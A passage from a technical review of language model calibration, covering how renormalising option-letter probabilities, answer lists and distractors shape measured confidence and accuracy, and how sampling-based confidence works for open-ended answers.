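The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which Müller and colleagues had to leave out, is an extreme case, because none of the four prompts put a letter among its 20 most likely tokens on any question. The letters could still have had some probability, up to 1/21 (4.8%) for any one letter and, in theory, up to 4/24 (about 17%) for all four together. When the researchers restricted the output to the four letters, the model gave a valid answer to every question, but that doesn't show it was responding to the questions.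 The prompt or the way the researchers read the letters may be partly at fault. *Mind the Gap* reports that a smaller base model from the same family, Gemma 3 4B, was well calibrated on MMLU when the space and letter were counted as one token.

A more direct test would group questions by renormalised confidence and, within each group, compare accuracy at high and low letter mass. If answers with a renormalised confidence of 0.60 were right 65% of the time at high letter mass and 45% at low letter mass, rescaling would be discarding information about correctness. If they were right 60% of the time at both, it would not. The differences between prompts show that much of the missing probability comes from format, but a smaller part could still reflect doubt about particular questions.

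### What probabilities that sum to one can express

Rescaling also restricts the values that confidence can take. If $k$ option probabilities sum to one, their average is $1/k$, and the largest can't be below the average:

$$\max_l \tilde{P}(l) \ge \frac{1}{k}$$

Before rescaling, even the most likely option letter can have a probability close to zero. After rescaling, its probability is at least 50% when there are two options and at least 25% when there are four. Complete doubt can then appear only as equal probabilities, such as 25% for each of four options.

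Rescaled probabilities can still show a model's uncertainty. On MMLU-Pro, where the floor is only 10%, Llama-3.2-3B got 22.7% of the questions right in Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, with a renormalised ECE of 0.085. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so this model's mean confidence was between about 14% and 31%. Its probability was spread over the letters, in line with its low accuracy. Gemma-3-4B got 15.7% right, but its ECE was 0.497, so its letter probabilities were a much worse guide to its accuracy.

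A flat distribution over the options can represent the belief that each is equally likely to be right, but not the belief that none of them is. Suppose a model gives B 0.42, A 0.14, and C and D 0.07 each, with the remaining 0.30 on the words "None of these". Rescaling gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the same as in the opening example. This is sensible if the list is certain to contain the answer, because it removes a possibility known to be false and keeps the proportions of the others. But if the answer may be missing, rescaling removes a possibility that could be true. Kadavath and colleagues recognise this limit when they say that a model can be calibrated on such questions merely by weighing the concrete options against each other.

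The floor also limits the calibration error from underconfidence to $1 - 1/k$, which is the gap when a model gives each of the $k$ options a probability of $1/k$ and is always right.

| Options | Lowest possible confidence | Largest possible underconfidence | Ten equal-width bins that can fill up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |

Mistral's raw ECE of 0.891 on film reviews came from extreme underconfidence. With only two labels, the more likely one must have a probability of at least 0.50 after rescaling, so underconfidence could then account for an ECE of at most 0.50. This guaranteed part of the improvement, but it can't explain the whole fall to 0.066.

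Overconfidence has no such limit, because a model can put all its probability on a wrong letter however many options there are. But the typical error still depends on the number of options. A model that picks at random and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.50 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.90 with ten, because random guesses are right less often when there are more options. Karmakar and Chatterjee prefer rescaled probabilities partly because they make tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. Rescaling does remove differences caused by format, but an ECE of 0.10 on a two-option test still doesn't mean quite the same as 0.10 on a ten-option test.

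Software limits can distort the probabilities further, because many programs return only the most likely tokens and the sum may leave out some of the letters. If only one valid letter is returned, its renormalised probability is exactly 1, however small its raw probability was. Karmakar and Chatterjee requested 200 tokens, which included all the valid labels for 98.0% of the film reviews but only 78.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions. They regard the effect as minor because the missing labels had so little probability. It could be larger in a study that requests only 20 tokens.

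### Whether Jev drops an "uncertain" answer

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) suggests that rescaling may remove doubt from the answers of TypeSafe AI's Jev. Porcedda wrote 92 problems in 365 versions, each with enough information to calculate the exact probability of a statement. For example, if a collection contains 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another, the probability of drawing the first kind is 0.8. Jev answered in three ways: with a direct probability that the statement was true, with a choice between "False" and "True", and with a rating on ten levels from completely false to completely true.

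The direct probabilities differed from the correct ones by 0.082 on average. The ratings, converted to numbers between 0 and 1, differed by 0.114. For the choice between "False" and "True", the average error was 0.236. Jev tended to give "True" a very high probability when the correct value was at least one half.

Porcedda's explanation is that Jev divides its probability between true ($T$), uncertain ($U$) and false ($F$), and that the choice format drops the uncertain part and rescales the rest:

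$$P_{\text{choice}}(\text{True}) = \frac{T}{T + F}$$

In one example, $T$ is 0.400, $U$ is 0.367 and $F$ is 0.233. Removing $U$ raises 0.400 to 0.632, so a statement that is probably false appears probably true. To test the idea, Porcedda took $T$ from the ratings and estimated $U$ from a curve with two adjustable parameters. The formula explained about 83% of the variation in the choice probabilities. Applying it in reverse brought the choice probabilities closer to the correct values, and the median score, defined as one minus the error, rose from 0.771 to 0.903. The paper's headline score of 0.978 is not comparable, because it gives full marks whenever the correct value falls within a range.

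The fit suggests a hidden third answer, but Porcedda never observed the uncertain part directly, and the formula subtracts all of it from the probability of "False". For a statement with a 50% chance of being true, the fitted curve gives $T$ = 0.50, $U$ = 0.34 and $F$ = 0.16, so the choice format would report about 0.76 for "True". If the uncertain part came equally from "True" and "False", rescaling would leave the answer at 0.50. A simple preference for the word "True" could also produce the distortion without any hidden third answer, and Porcedda accepts that the results do not prove that Jev represents one. The study also does not show that Jev's probabilities come from letters, so it illustrates what rescaling could hide but is not evidence about base models.

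Some similar systems have a separate output for declining to answer. *UniJev* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared models of this kind. For two of them, Verdict and OmniJev, it stored the abstention probability separately and calculated the option probabilities given that the model answered. Researchers can do the same with letters by recording the letter mass next to the renormalised confidence. Anyone using the results could then tell a confidence of 0.60 with a letter mass of 0.99 from the same confidence with a letter mass of 0.10, and check whether answers with low letter mass are wrong more often.

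## What the model gains from being shown a list that contains the answer

Rescaling removes the probability that a model gives to tokens other than the option letters. The list of options similarly removes any answer that isn't on it. On the planet question, a model that would otherwise have answered "Jupiter" has to choose between Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth. The list helps even if the letters already have all the probability, in which case rescaling changes nothing.

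### Different beliefs can produce the same letters

Suppose a model has to answer a question with no options. Let $q(a)$ be its belief in the answer $a$, meaning the total probability of all the replies that express $a$, however worded. (Researchers estimate this in several ways, and the argument works for any of them.) Now suppose the model sees a list $S$ and treats it only as information that one of the listed answers is correct. Its belief in each option becomes a conditional probability:

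$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{q(a)}{q(S)}, \qquad q(S) = \sum_{b \in S} q(b)$$

The following two models have very different beliefs before they see the list.

| Answer | Model 1, no list | Model 2, no list | Either model, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

With the list, both models give A a probability of 60%. Without it, if A is correct, a reply sampled from Model 1 is right 60% of the time, and one from Model 2 only 12% of the time. The total probability on the four letters can't be used to tell the models apart, because it could be 100% for both once they see the options.

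Calibration over a list therefore doesn't determine calibration over open answers. Suppose that on many questions like this one, the option given 60% is right 60% of the time, so both models are perfectly calibrated at that level. Without a list, Model 2's calibration on the same questions depends on how its other 0.80 of probability is distributed. If 0.70 is on a single unlisted answer, that answer becomes the model's first choice with 70% confidence, but it is always wrong because the correct answer is always on the list. The model is then severely overconfident. If the 0.80 is spread thinly over hundreds of answers, A is still the first choice and is right 60% of the time, but the model's confidence in it is only 12%, so the model is severely underconfident.

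### When the choice of wrong options matters

The formula is correct only if the choice of wrong options, or distractors, carries no further information about which option is right. Let $w(S \mid a)$ be the probability that the writer of the test would have produced the list $S$ if $a$ were the correct answer. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{q(a)\, w(S \mid a)}{\sum_{b \in S} q(b)\, w(S \mid b)}$$

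This simplifies to $q(a)/q(S)$ if $w$ is the same for every option on the list, as it is when the list is fixed. For example, if every film review in a test comes with the options "positive" and "negative", the list is the same whichever is correct.

Exam writers often start from the correct answer and look for tempting mistakes to put beside it. Suppose a model gives a popular misconception 0.40 and the correct answer 0.20, and then sees a question that lists only those two. Simple conditioning gives the misconception 0.40 / 0.60 = 67%. But if the misconception is wrong, a writer is very likely to use it as the distractor, say with probability 0.90. If it were true, the writer would have been much less likely to pick this particular alternative, say with probability 0.10. The probability of the misconception is then

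$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.10}{0.40 \times 0.10 + 0.20 \times 0.90} \approx 0.18$$

A model that had learned how writers choose distractors would assign the correct answer a probability of 82%, without knowing anything more about the subject. As in the earlier example of the longest option, the letter probabilities could be well calibrated on the exam, but the extra accuracy would disappear when the model had to answer without a list.

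### Choosing an option without seeing the question

One way to look for such patterns is to hide the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the lettered options, followed by "Answer:". Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may give the answer away.

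To find the source of this accuracy, the researchers first tested whether the models had memorised the answer key. They showed them each question with four copies of the correct answer, blank options, or no options. A model that remembered the letter could still have given it, but accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and barely. The researchers also asked the models to judge each option on its own as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options, which suggests that they also compared the options with one another. A model could notice, for example, that one option is an even number and the other three are odd. On HellaSwag, however, two of the models did better with single options.

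A model may also infer the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked models to write the missing question and then answer it, and the models were about as accurate as when they chose an option directly. For Llama 2 70B on ARC, the researchers examined 43 cases in which the model chose the correct option and one of the options answered its invented question. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original. Some lists of options fit only a few sensible questions, so above-chance accuracy without the question does not prove that the distractors were badly chosen.

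Training a model to pick the correct option without seeing the question shows how much information the options can contain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with the small model Qwen3-4B in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, and tested it on items it had not seen in training.

| Test | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
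| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

These figures include lucky guesses. A model that could solve 19% of MMLU from the options alone and guessed the rest would also score 39%. For MMLU-Pro, the equivalent share is 34%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. Repairing a test is difficult. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen to reduce such problems, yet the trained model did better on it than on the original. In the original TruthfulQA, the correct answer was often the odd one out among four options, so the second version has only one wrong option per question. Cues like these could partly explain why Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated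 on the original TruthfulQA.

A model that can see the question does not necessarily use these patterns. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Large models also score far above 39% on MMLU, so the patterns in its options can't account for most of their accuracy. The patterns may still affect a model's confidence on questions it knows little about.

### Elimination, recognition and working backwards

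The list also helps when its distractors contain no cues, partly because the model can eliminate options. A model that can't identify which of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars has the shortest year may still have learned that planets closer to the Sun have shorter years, and that Venus is closer than Earth or Mars. Ruling out Earth and Mars then raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. The same kind of partial knowledge helps much less on an open question. Ruling out half of 1,000 equally likely answers only raises the chance of being right from 0.1% to 0.2%.

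Another reason is recognition, where a model selects an answer that it would not have produced. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, studied this with pruned models, which developers have made cheaper to run by removing some of the weights. They started with questions that the full version of Qwen3-8B answered correctly both with and without options. After they removed half the weights, the model could no longer answer 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili, but still selected the correct option. On such questions over all the languages tested, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible next tokens. It was therefore behind only a few competitors, and a list that left them out could put it first. (This test scored the full text of each option, so the effect does not depend on letters.)

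Wen and colleagues also had the model write its answer after seeing different lists, to check whether a list helps merely by showing what kind of answer to give.

| Answers listed in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Three distractors, without the correct answer | 42.2% |
| Four unrelated answers | 32.1% |
| The correct answer and three distractors | 75.8% |

The distractors show the expected type of answer, but accuracy fell when the correct answer was missing, so the 29-point gain came from having the correct answer on the list. Part of that gain may reflect stricter marking of open answers, where the model has no options to show how precise its answer has to be. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the full model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The researchers count the pruned model's answer as an error, although 1427 is in the 15th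 century.

On calculation problems, a model that has reached the wrong result can still pick the right answer from a list. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 670 atmospheric science problems in two forms. In one, the model chose from four options, and in the other it saw no options and had to write a program that calculated the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.5% right with options and 61.9% without them, even when the researchers accepted any calculated result within 20% of the correct value.

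They corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing. If a model knows some answers and guesses blindly among $k$ options on the rest, and it gets a share $p$ right overall, the share it knows is

$$\frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The correction reduces Gemini's score only from 94.5% to 92.7%. Across the six models compared, corrected scores with options were still 20 to 39 points higher than scores without them. The gap was 12 to 27 points after Ran and colleagues removed problems with faulty answer keys. For the weaker models, some of the gap may come from difficulty writing programs.

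The models' responses show how the list helped. When a model's program gave a badly wrong value, the model often calculated the same value in its multiple-choice response and then gave the nearest option. Sometimes it noted that the calculated value was not on the list. The conditional formula does not describe this case, because a model that puts all its belief on an unlisted value has $q(S) = 0$, which makes $q(a)/q(S)$ undefined. The list gives such a model new evidence that its calculation is wrong, along with a few values to correct it to.

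### How much accuracy depends on the options

Two other studies measured the combined effect of this help by asking the same questions with and without options. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, removed the options from GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Five language models judged each open answer against the reference answer by majority vote. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on questions about the day's news, which had five options in the multiple-choice version. Three language models graded the open answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them.

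In the following table, the corrected scores for these two tests use the formula above.

| Test | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, mean of 11 models | 66% | 55% | 51% |
| GPQA Diamond, best model | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| News questions, six chatbots | 86.9% | 84% | 70.2–71.1% |

Blind guessing could explain about 11 of the 15 points that the average model lost on GPQA Diamond, but only about 3 of the 14 points between the best scores. It explains a similarly small part of the gap on the news questions. Strong models guess less often, so most of their loss must have other causes, likely that they can no longer eliminate wrong options or recognize the right one. Stricter marking of open answers may add to the gap, and the options could also have given the news chatbots useful search terms.

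The gap on the news questions ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same. This comparison used questions from a single day, and Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the 150.

When the options were removed from GPQA Diamond, all 18 models in Chen's open test failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. With the options present, no question was missed by every model. Luck alone makes such a complete failure rare in multiple choice, because if 18 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 99.4% of the time. The count of 10 falls to 3 if an answer needs only one judge's approval to be marked correct, and rises to 19 if it needs approval from all the judges.

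A model that picks the right letter may be unable to produce the answer itself, and average scores do not show how often this happens. Chandak and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice results on difficult mathematics problems with the correctness of its own written answers. Agreement was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but could not produce the right answer.

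These studies measured accuracy, but their results also limit how well letter probabilities can serve as confidence in open answers. Suppose a model answers 91% of questions correctly with options and 77% without, and its letter probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Its average confidence in the letters it chooses is then 91%. Using those probabilities as confidence in its open answers would overstate its accuracy by 14 points on average.

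### What happens to stated confidence

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) measured confidence as well as accuracy, with and without answer options. The 4,326 questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for language models. GPT-4o mini wrote three distractors for each. Six post-trained models answered every question without options, then again with the correct answer and the distractors listed in random order. The models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, so the study did not measure letter probabilities. Chhikara also told the models in the prompt that the correct answer was among the options.

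| Model | Accuracy, open | Accuracy, with options | ECE, open | ECE, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |

Showing the options greatly reduced every model's expected calibration error (ECE), by an amount close to the rise in accuracy. For GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy rose by 45.0 points and ECE fell by 44.7. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, GPT-4 Turbo's average confidence was about 82% with or without options. Adding the options lowered GPT-4o's from about 80% to 77%, and Llama 3 8B's from about 86% to 80%. These estimates are rough, partly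 because the models left some of the open-ended questions unanswered.

The models therefore seem to have stated nearly the same confidence in both formats. GPT-4o became well calibrated mainly because its accuracy rose to about the level of confidence it was already stating. The small models stated similar confidence but got fewer than half the questions right, so they remained badly overconfident. The prompts may have helped keep confidence similar across formats, because both included sample answers with the same scores, such as 91 for Paris as the capital of France. The lower ECE is weak evidence that the options helped the models judge how likely they were to be right.

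Blind guessing again explains only part of the higher accuracy. If Llama 3 8B had kept all its correct open answers and guessed on the remaining questions, it would have got about 29% right, compared with 44.0% in the test. GPT-4o would have got about 51%, compared with 73.4%. The rest of the gain could come from elimination, recognition, or cues in the distractors that GPT-4o mini wrote.

Distractors can also lead a model away from an answer it would have given correctly. Llama 3 8B lost a larger share of its correct open answers this way than GPT-4o did. Adding the options turned 62 of its about 207 correct answers into errors (30%), compared with 137 of roughly 1,520 for GPT-4o (9%). Chhikara concludes instead that larger models are more prone to this, because harmful changes made up 8% of all helpful and harmful changes for GPT-4o and 4% for Llama 3 8B. That comparison doesn't account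 for GPT-4o having many more correct open answers to lose.

### When the answer may not be on the list

Kadavath and colleagues removed the guarantee that one of the listed answers is correct by replacing the last option with "none of the above". This change should distinguish the two models in the first table. If D became "none of the above", Model 1 should give it 0.10 and Model 2 should give it 0.82. On MMLU, the change greatly reduced accuracy and made the probability of the last option much less well calibrated. Even the model with 52 billion parameters chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not help. This suggests that good calibration over concrete options depends partly on the guarantee that one of them is right. However, "none of the above" is an unusual option. It has no content to recognise, and a model may have learned from its training text how often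 the phrase is correct in exams, which could be much less often than in this test. The phrase itself, as well as too much probability on the remaining options, may therefore explain why the model chose it too rarely. The solved examples could have corrected a wrong estimate of how often the phrase was right, so their failure to help weakens this objection but does not rule it out.

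## Why the result only partly carries over to open answers

A chatbot usually answers questions without a list of options. No single token then represents a whole answer the way "B" represents Mercury, because the same answer can be worded in many ways, most of them several tokens long. Researchers therefore have to choose which of the model's probabilities to treat as its confidence, and that choice can determine whether the model looks calibrated.

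### One answer, many strings

Suppose someone asks a weak model for the capital of France, and its possible replies have these probabilities.

| Reply | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 0.30 | Lyon |
| "Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 0.20 | Paris |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.15 | Paris |
| All other replies | 0.10 | Various |

The three replies that name Paris have a total probability of 0.60, but each is less likely than "Lyon". A researcher who took the most probable string as the model's answer would therefore record a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.30.

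As with an option in words, the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For "The capital is Paris", leaving out the token that ends the reply, the calculation might be

$$0.20 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.88 \approx 0.15$$

The lowest factor, 0.20, is the probability of starting with "The", which is a matter of style. Only the last factor, 0.88, depends mainly on geography. No factor can be above one, so an extra token can never raise the product. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token reply has a probability of 0.77 and a fifty-token reply 0.08. A low string probability may therefore mean only that the reply is long.

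A common correction for length takes the $n$th root of the probability of an $n$-token string, which gives the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This raises "The capital is Paris" from 0.15 to 0.62 and "It's Paris", counted as three tokens, from 0.20 to 0.58. The one-token replies stay at 0.30 and 0.25. The four scores now add up to 1.76, so they can't be the probabilities of four different replies. They may still help to rank the replies, but we have no reason to expect a reply with a score of 0.62 to be right 62% of the time.

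*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this splitting of probability between wordings its name. One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list, leaving less for "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" when the other option was written "U.S. of A.".

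To correct for rare wordings, Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on the easier ARC questions from 73.5% to 63.3%. The ratio can exceed one, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. It can therefore help select an option but can't serve as a calibrated probability.

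Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out how much probability other wordings could be taking from the listed ones. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the listed options and $G_l$ for all the strings that mean the same as option $l$, the amount is

$$\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \big(P(G_l) - P(l)\big) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} P(l)$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if every one of them meant "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, so the choice would not change. When Wiegreffe and colleagues put the options and two solved examples in the prompt, other wordings could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices on each of three datasets. A list therefore settles the wording of an answer as well as ruling out answers that are not on it. (This didn't always help: showing the options lowered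 the accuracy of two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 Curie.)

An open question has no list of options to limit the answers, and nobody can add up the probabilities of every string that means "Paris". *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) used an open version of MMLU. Nakkiran and colleagues cite the paper among several studies that, in their view, left it unclear whether models are calibrated on the meaning of their answers without special training.

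### Counting answers instead of strings

Repeated sampling gives an estimate of the total probability of an answer without a list of its wordings. A researcher asks the model the same question many times at a temperature of 1, so that each reply appears with the probability the model gives it. The researcher then groups the replies by meaning and takes the share of the largest group. With $M$ replies $z_1, \dots, z_M$, this meaning-level confidence is

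$$\hat{c} = \max_k \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[z_i \text{ expresses answer } k]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fifty replies from the weak model might include 13 of "Paris", 10 of "It's Paris", 8 of "The capital is Paris", 14 of "Lyon" and 5 others. Paris is then the largest group with 31 replies, and the model's confidence is 0.62, close to the true total of 0.60. The answer counts as right if the largest group matches the reference answer, and calibration then has its usual meaning.

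Grouping equivalent answers is easy in mathematics, where a program can extract the final number. For factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues had another language model reduce each reply to a short answer and decide whether two answers, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA", were the same. Mistakenly treating one answer as two lowers the confidence, and merging two different answers raises it.

The share of replies that give the most common answer also tends to be slightly too high, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. The same replies determine which answer is most common and how common it is, so an answer that comes first by luck also gets an inflated share. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the larger share will average 62% with ten replies and 56% with fifty.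 To avoid this, Wang and colleagues choose the answer from half of the replies and measure its share in the other half.

Replies can agree and still be wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer fifty times out of fifty has a meaning-level confidence of 1 in that answer. Experiments on whether this happens often enough to spoil calibration give different results for base models and post-trained ones.

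### Base models that answer directly

According to the loss argument, a base model should be calibrated on open answers if it can predict how often its own replies will give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers used two factual datasets, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems). They took up to 10,000 questions from each and sampled 50 replies to every question. Five solved examples in the prompt showed the model whether to answer in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought).

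| Model and style of reply | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, reasoning first | Not tested | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, reasoning first | Not tested | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

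The top row is the main evidence that calibration can carry over from letters to open answers. The models saw no options and had a very large number of possible answers. They were also well calibrated when they replied in sentences, even though they could word each answer in many ways.

A base model can be calibrated on SimpleQA without knowing many of the answers. For example, if its fifty replies to a question name twenty different people and the most common name appears five times, its confidence in that name is 10%, which is calibrated if answers with that confidence are right one time in ten. When probabilities are renormalised over four letters, the most likely letter always gets at least 25%. Open answers have no such minimum, so an unsure model's confidence can be close to zero.

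Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration did not improve with accuracy among the base models that answered directly, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were mostly well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, who used option letters, found that larger models were better calibrated. Small models may be worse at connecting each letter to its option, a step that open answers don't require. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they also measured calibration error differently, with a version of ECE that blends nearby confidence values instead of sorting them into bins.

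The post-trained models were often miscalibrated on the same questions, so the problem can't be due to the questions alone. An overconfident model repeats an answer more often than its accuracy justifies. For example, a post-trained model might give the same name in 45 of 50 replies to a question, even though the names it repeats that often are right only half the time.

### Why reasoning can make a base model underconfident

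On GSM8K, base models were calibrated when they answered at once and underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose a model that reasons gets the right answer in 60% of its attempts, and its mistakes lead to many different wrong numbers. Out of fifty replies, about thirty will give the right answer, and each wrong number will appear only a few times. The most common answer is then almost certain to be right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often well short of unanimous.

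This underconfidence arises partly because the measure compares the chance that a single reply gives the most common answer, which it treats as the confidence, with the accuracy of a vote among fifty replies. In this example, a single reply chosen at random has a 60% chance of being right. But base models were calibrated on direct answers under the same measure, so the measure alone can't explain the difference.

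The loss argument explains the rest. A model that answers directly and gives 60% to answers that are always right can lower its loss simply by raising the probability of its top answer. A model that reasons first usually can't tell beforehand which answer it will reach. To make its replies agree more often, it would have to make fewer mistakes in its working, which means getting better at mathematics. Because no easy adjustment would lower its loss, the argument gives no reason to expect this model to be calibrated.

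Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model can learn to predict its own answers. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They sampled fifty replies to each GSM8K question from each of five Qwen2.5 base models and reduced every reply to its final answer. They then trained the added weights to produce those answers from the question without any working. They repeated this for all three styles of reply and tested the trained models on 2,000 other questions.

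The score was the difference between the trained predictor's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could achieve:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}[-\ln p_{\text{predictor}}(\text{answer})] - H(\text{the model's own answers})$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the model's answers are. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the entropy is 0.673 nats. A predictor that assigns 50% to each answer has a loss of 0.693, so the gap is 0.020, while one that assigns 60% and 40% has a gap of zero. The test doesn't require an answer key because the predictor only has to match how often the model gives each answer, including the wrong ones.

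Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. The combinations of model and answer style with large gaps and large calibration errors were those with reasoning, plus the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) replying in sentences. This supports the theory, but the evidence is limited to 15 combinations from one model family on one dataset. Most of the poorly calibrated combinations also involved reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning could have caused both problems. The smallest model's sentence replies are evidence against this, because they had both problems without any reasoning.

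### Token probabilities in long answers

Sampling fifty replies takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to get a calibrated confidence from the token probabilities of a single reply. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tried this with five post-trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the math problem sets GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. The models reasoned before giving a number, and the researchers compared the average probability of the tokens in that number with the average over the whole reply, including the reasoning.

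| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole reply | ECE, whole reply (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.556 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
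| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 |

For the Qwen model, the ECE of the answer tokens equals the error rate on both datasets (4.2% and 19.0%), as would happen if the model gave almost 100% probability to every number it wrote. The working has already determined the answer, as it has when a letter follows written reasoning, so the probability of the final tokens reflects almost no uncertainty.

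In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, averaging token probabilities over the whole reply gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens. Ma and colleagues found that in one of the models, tokens were slightly more probable in replies that ended in the right answer than in replies that ended in the wrong one. The difference was small at any single token but became visible when they averaged over the reply.

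The low ECEs on the easier problems are partly a coincidence, though. The Llama model's ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K puts its mean confidence there between 77% and 88%, and its mean confidence on GSMHard was about 81% if it was overconfident throughout. So its confidence hardly changed, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 35%. Average token probability depends heavily on how predictable the text is, and a wrong calculation can be as predictable as a right one.

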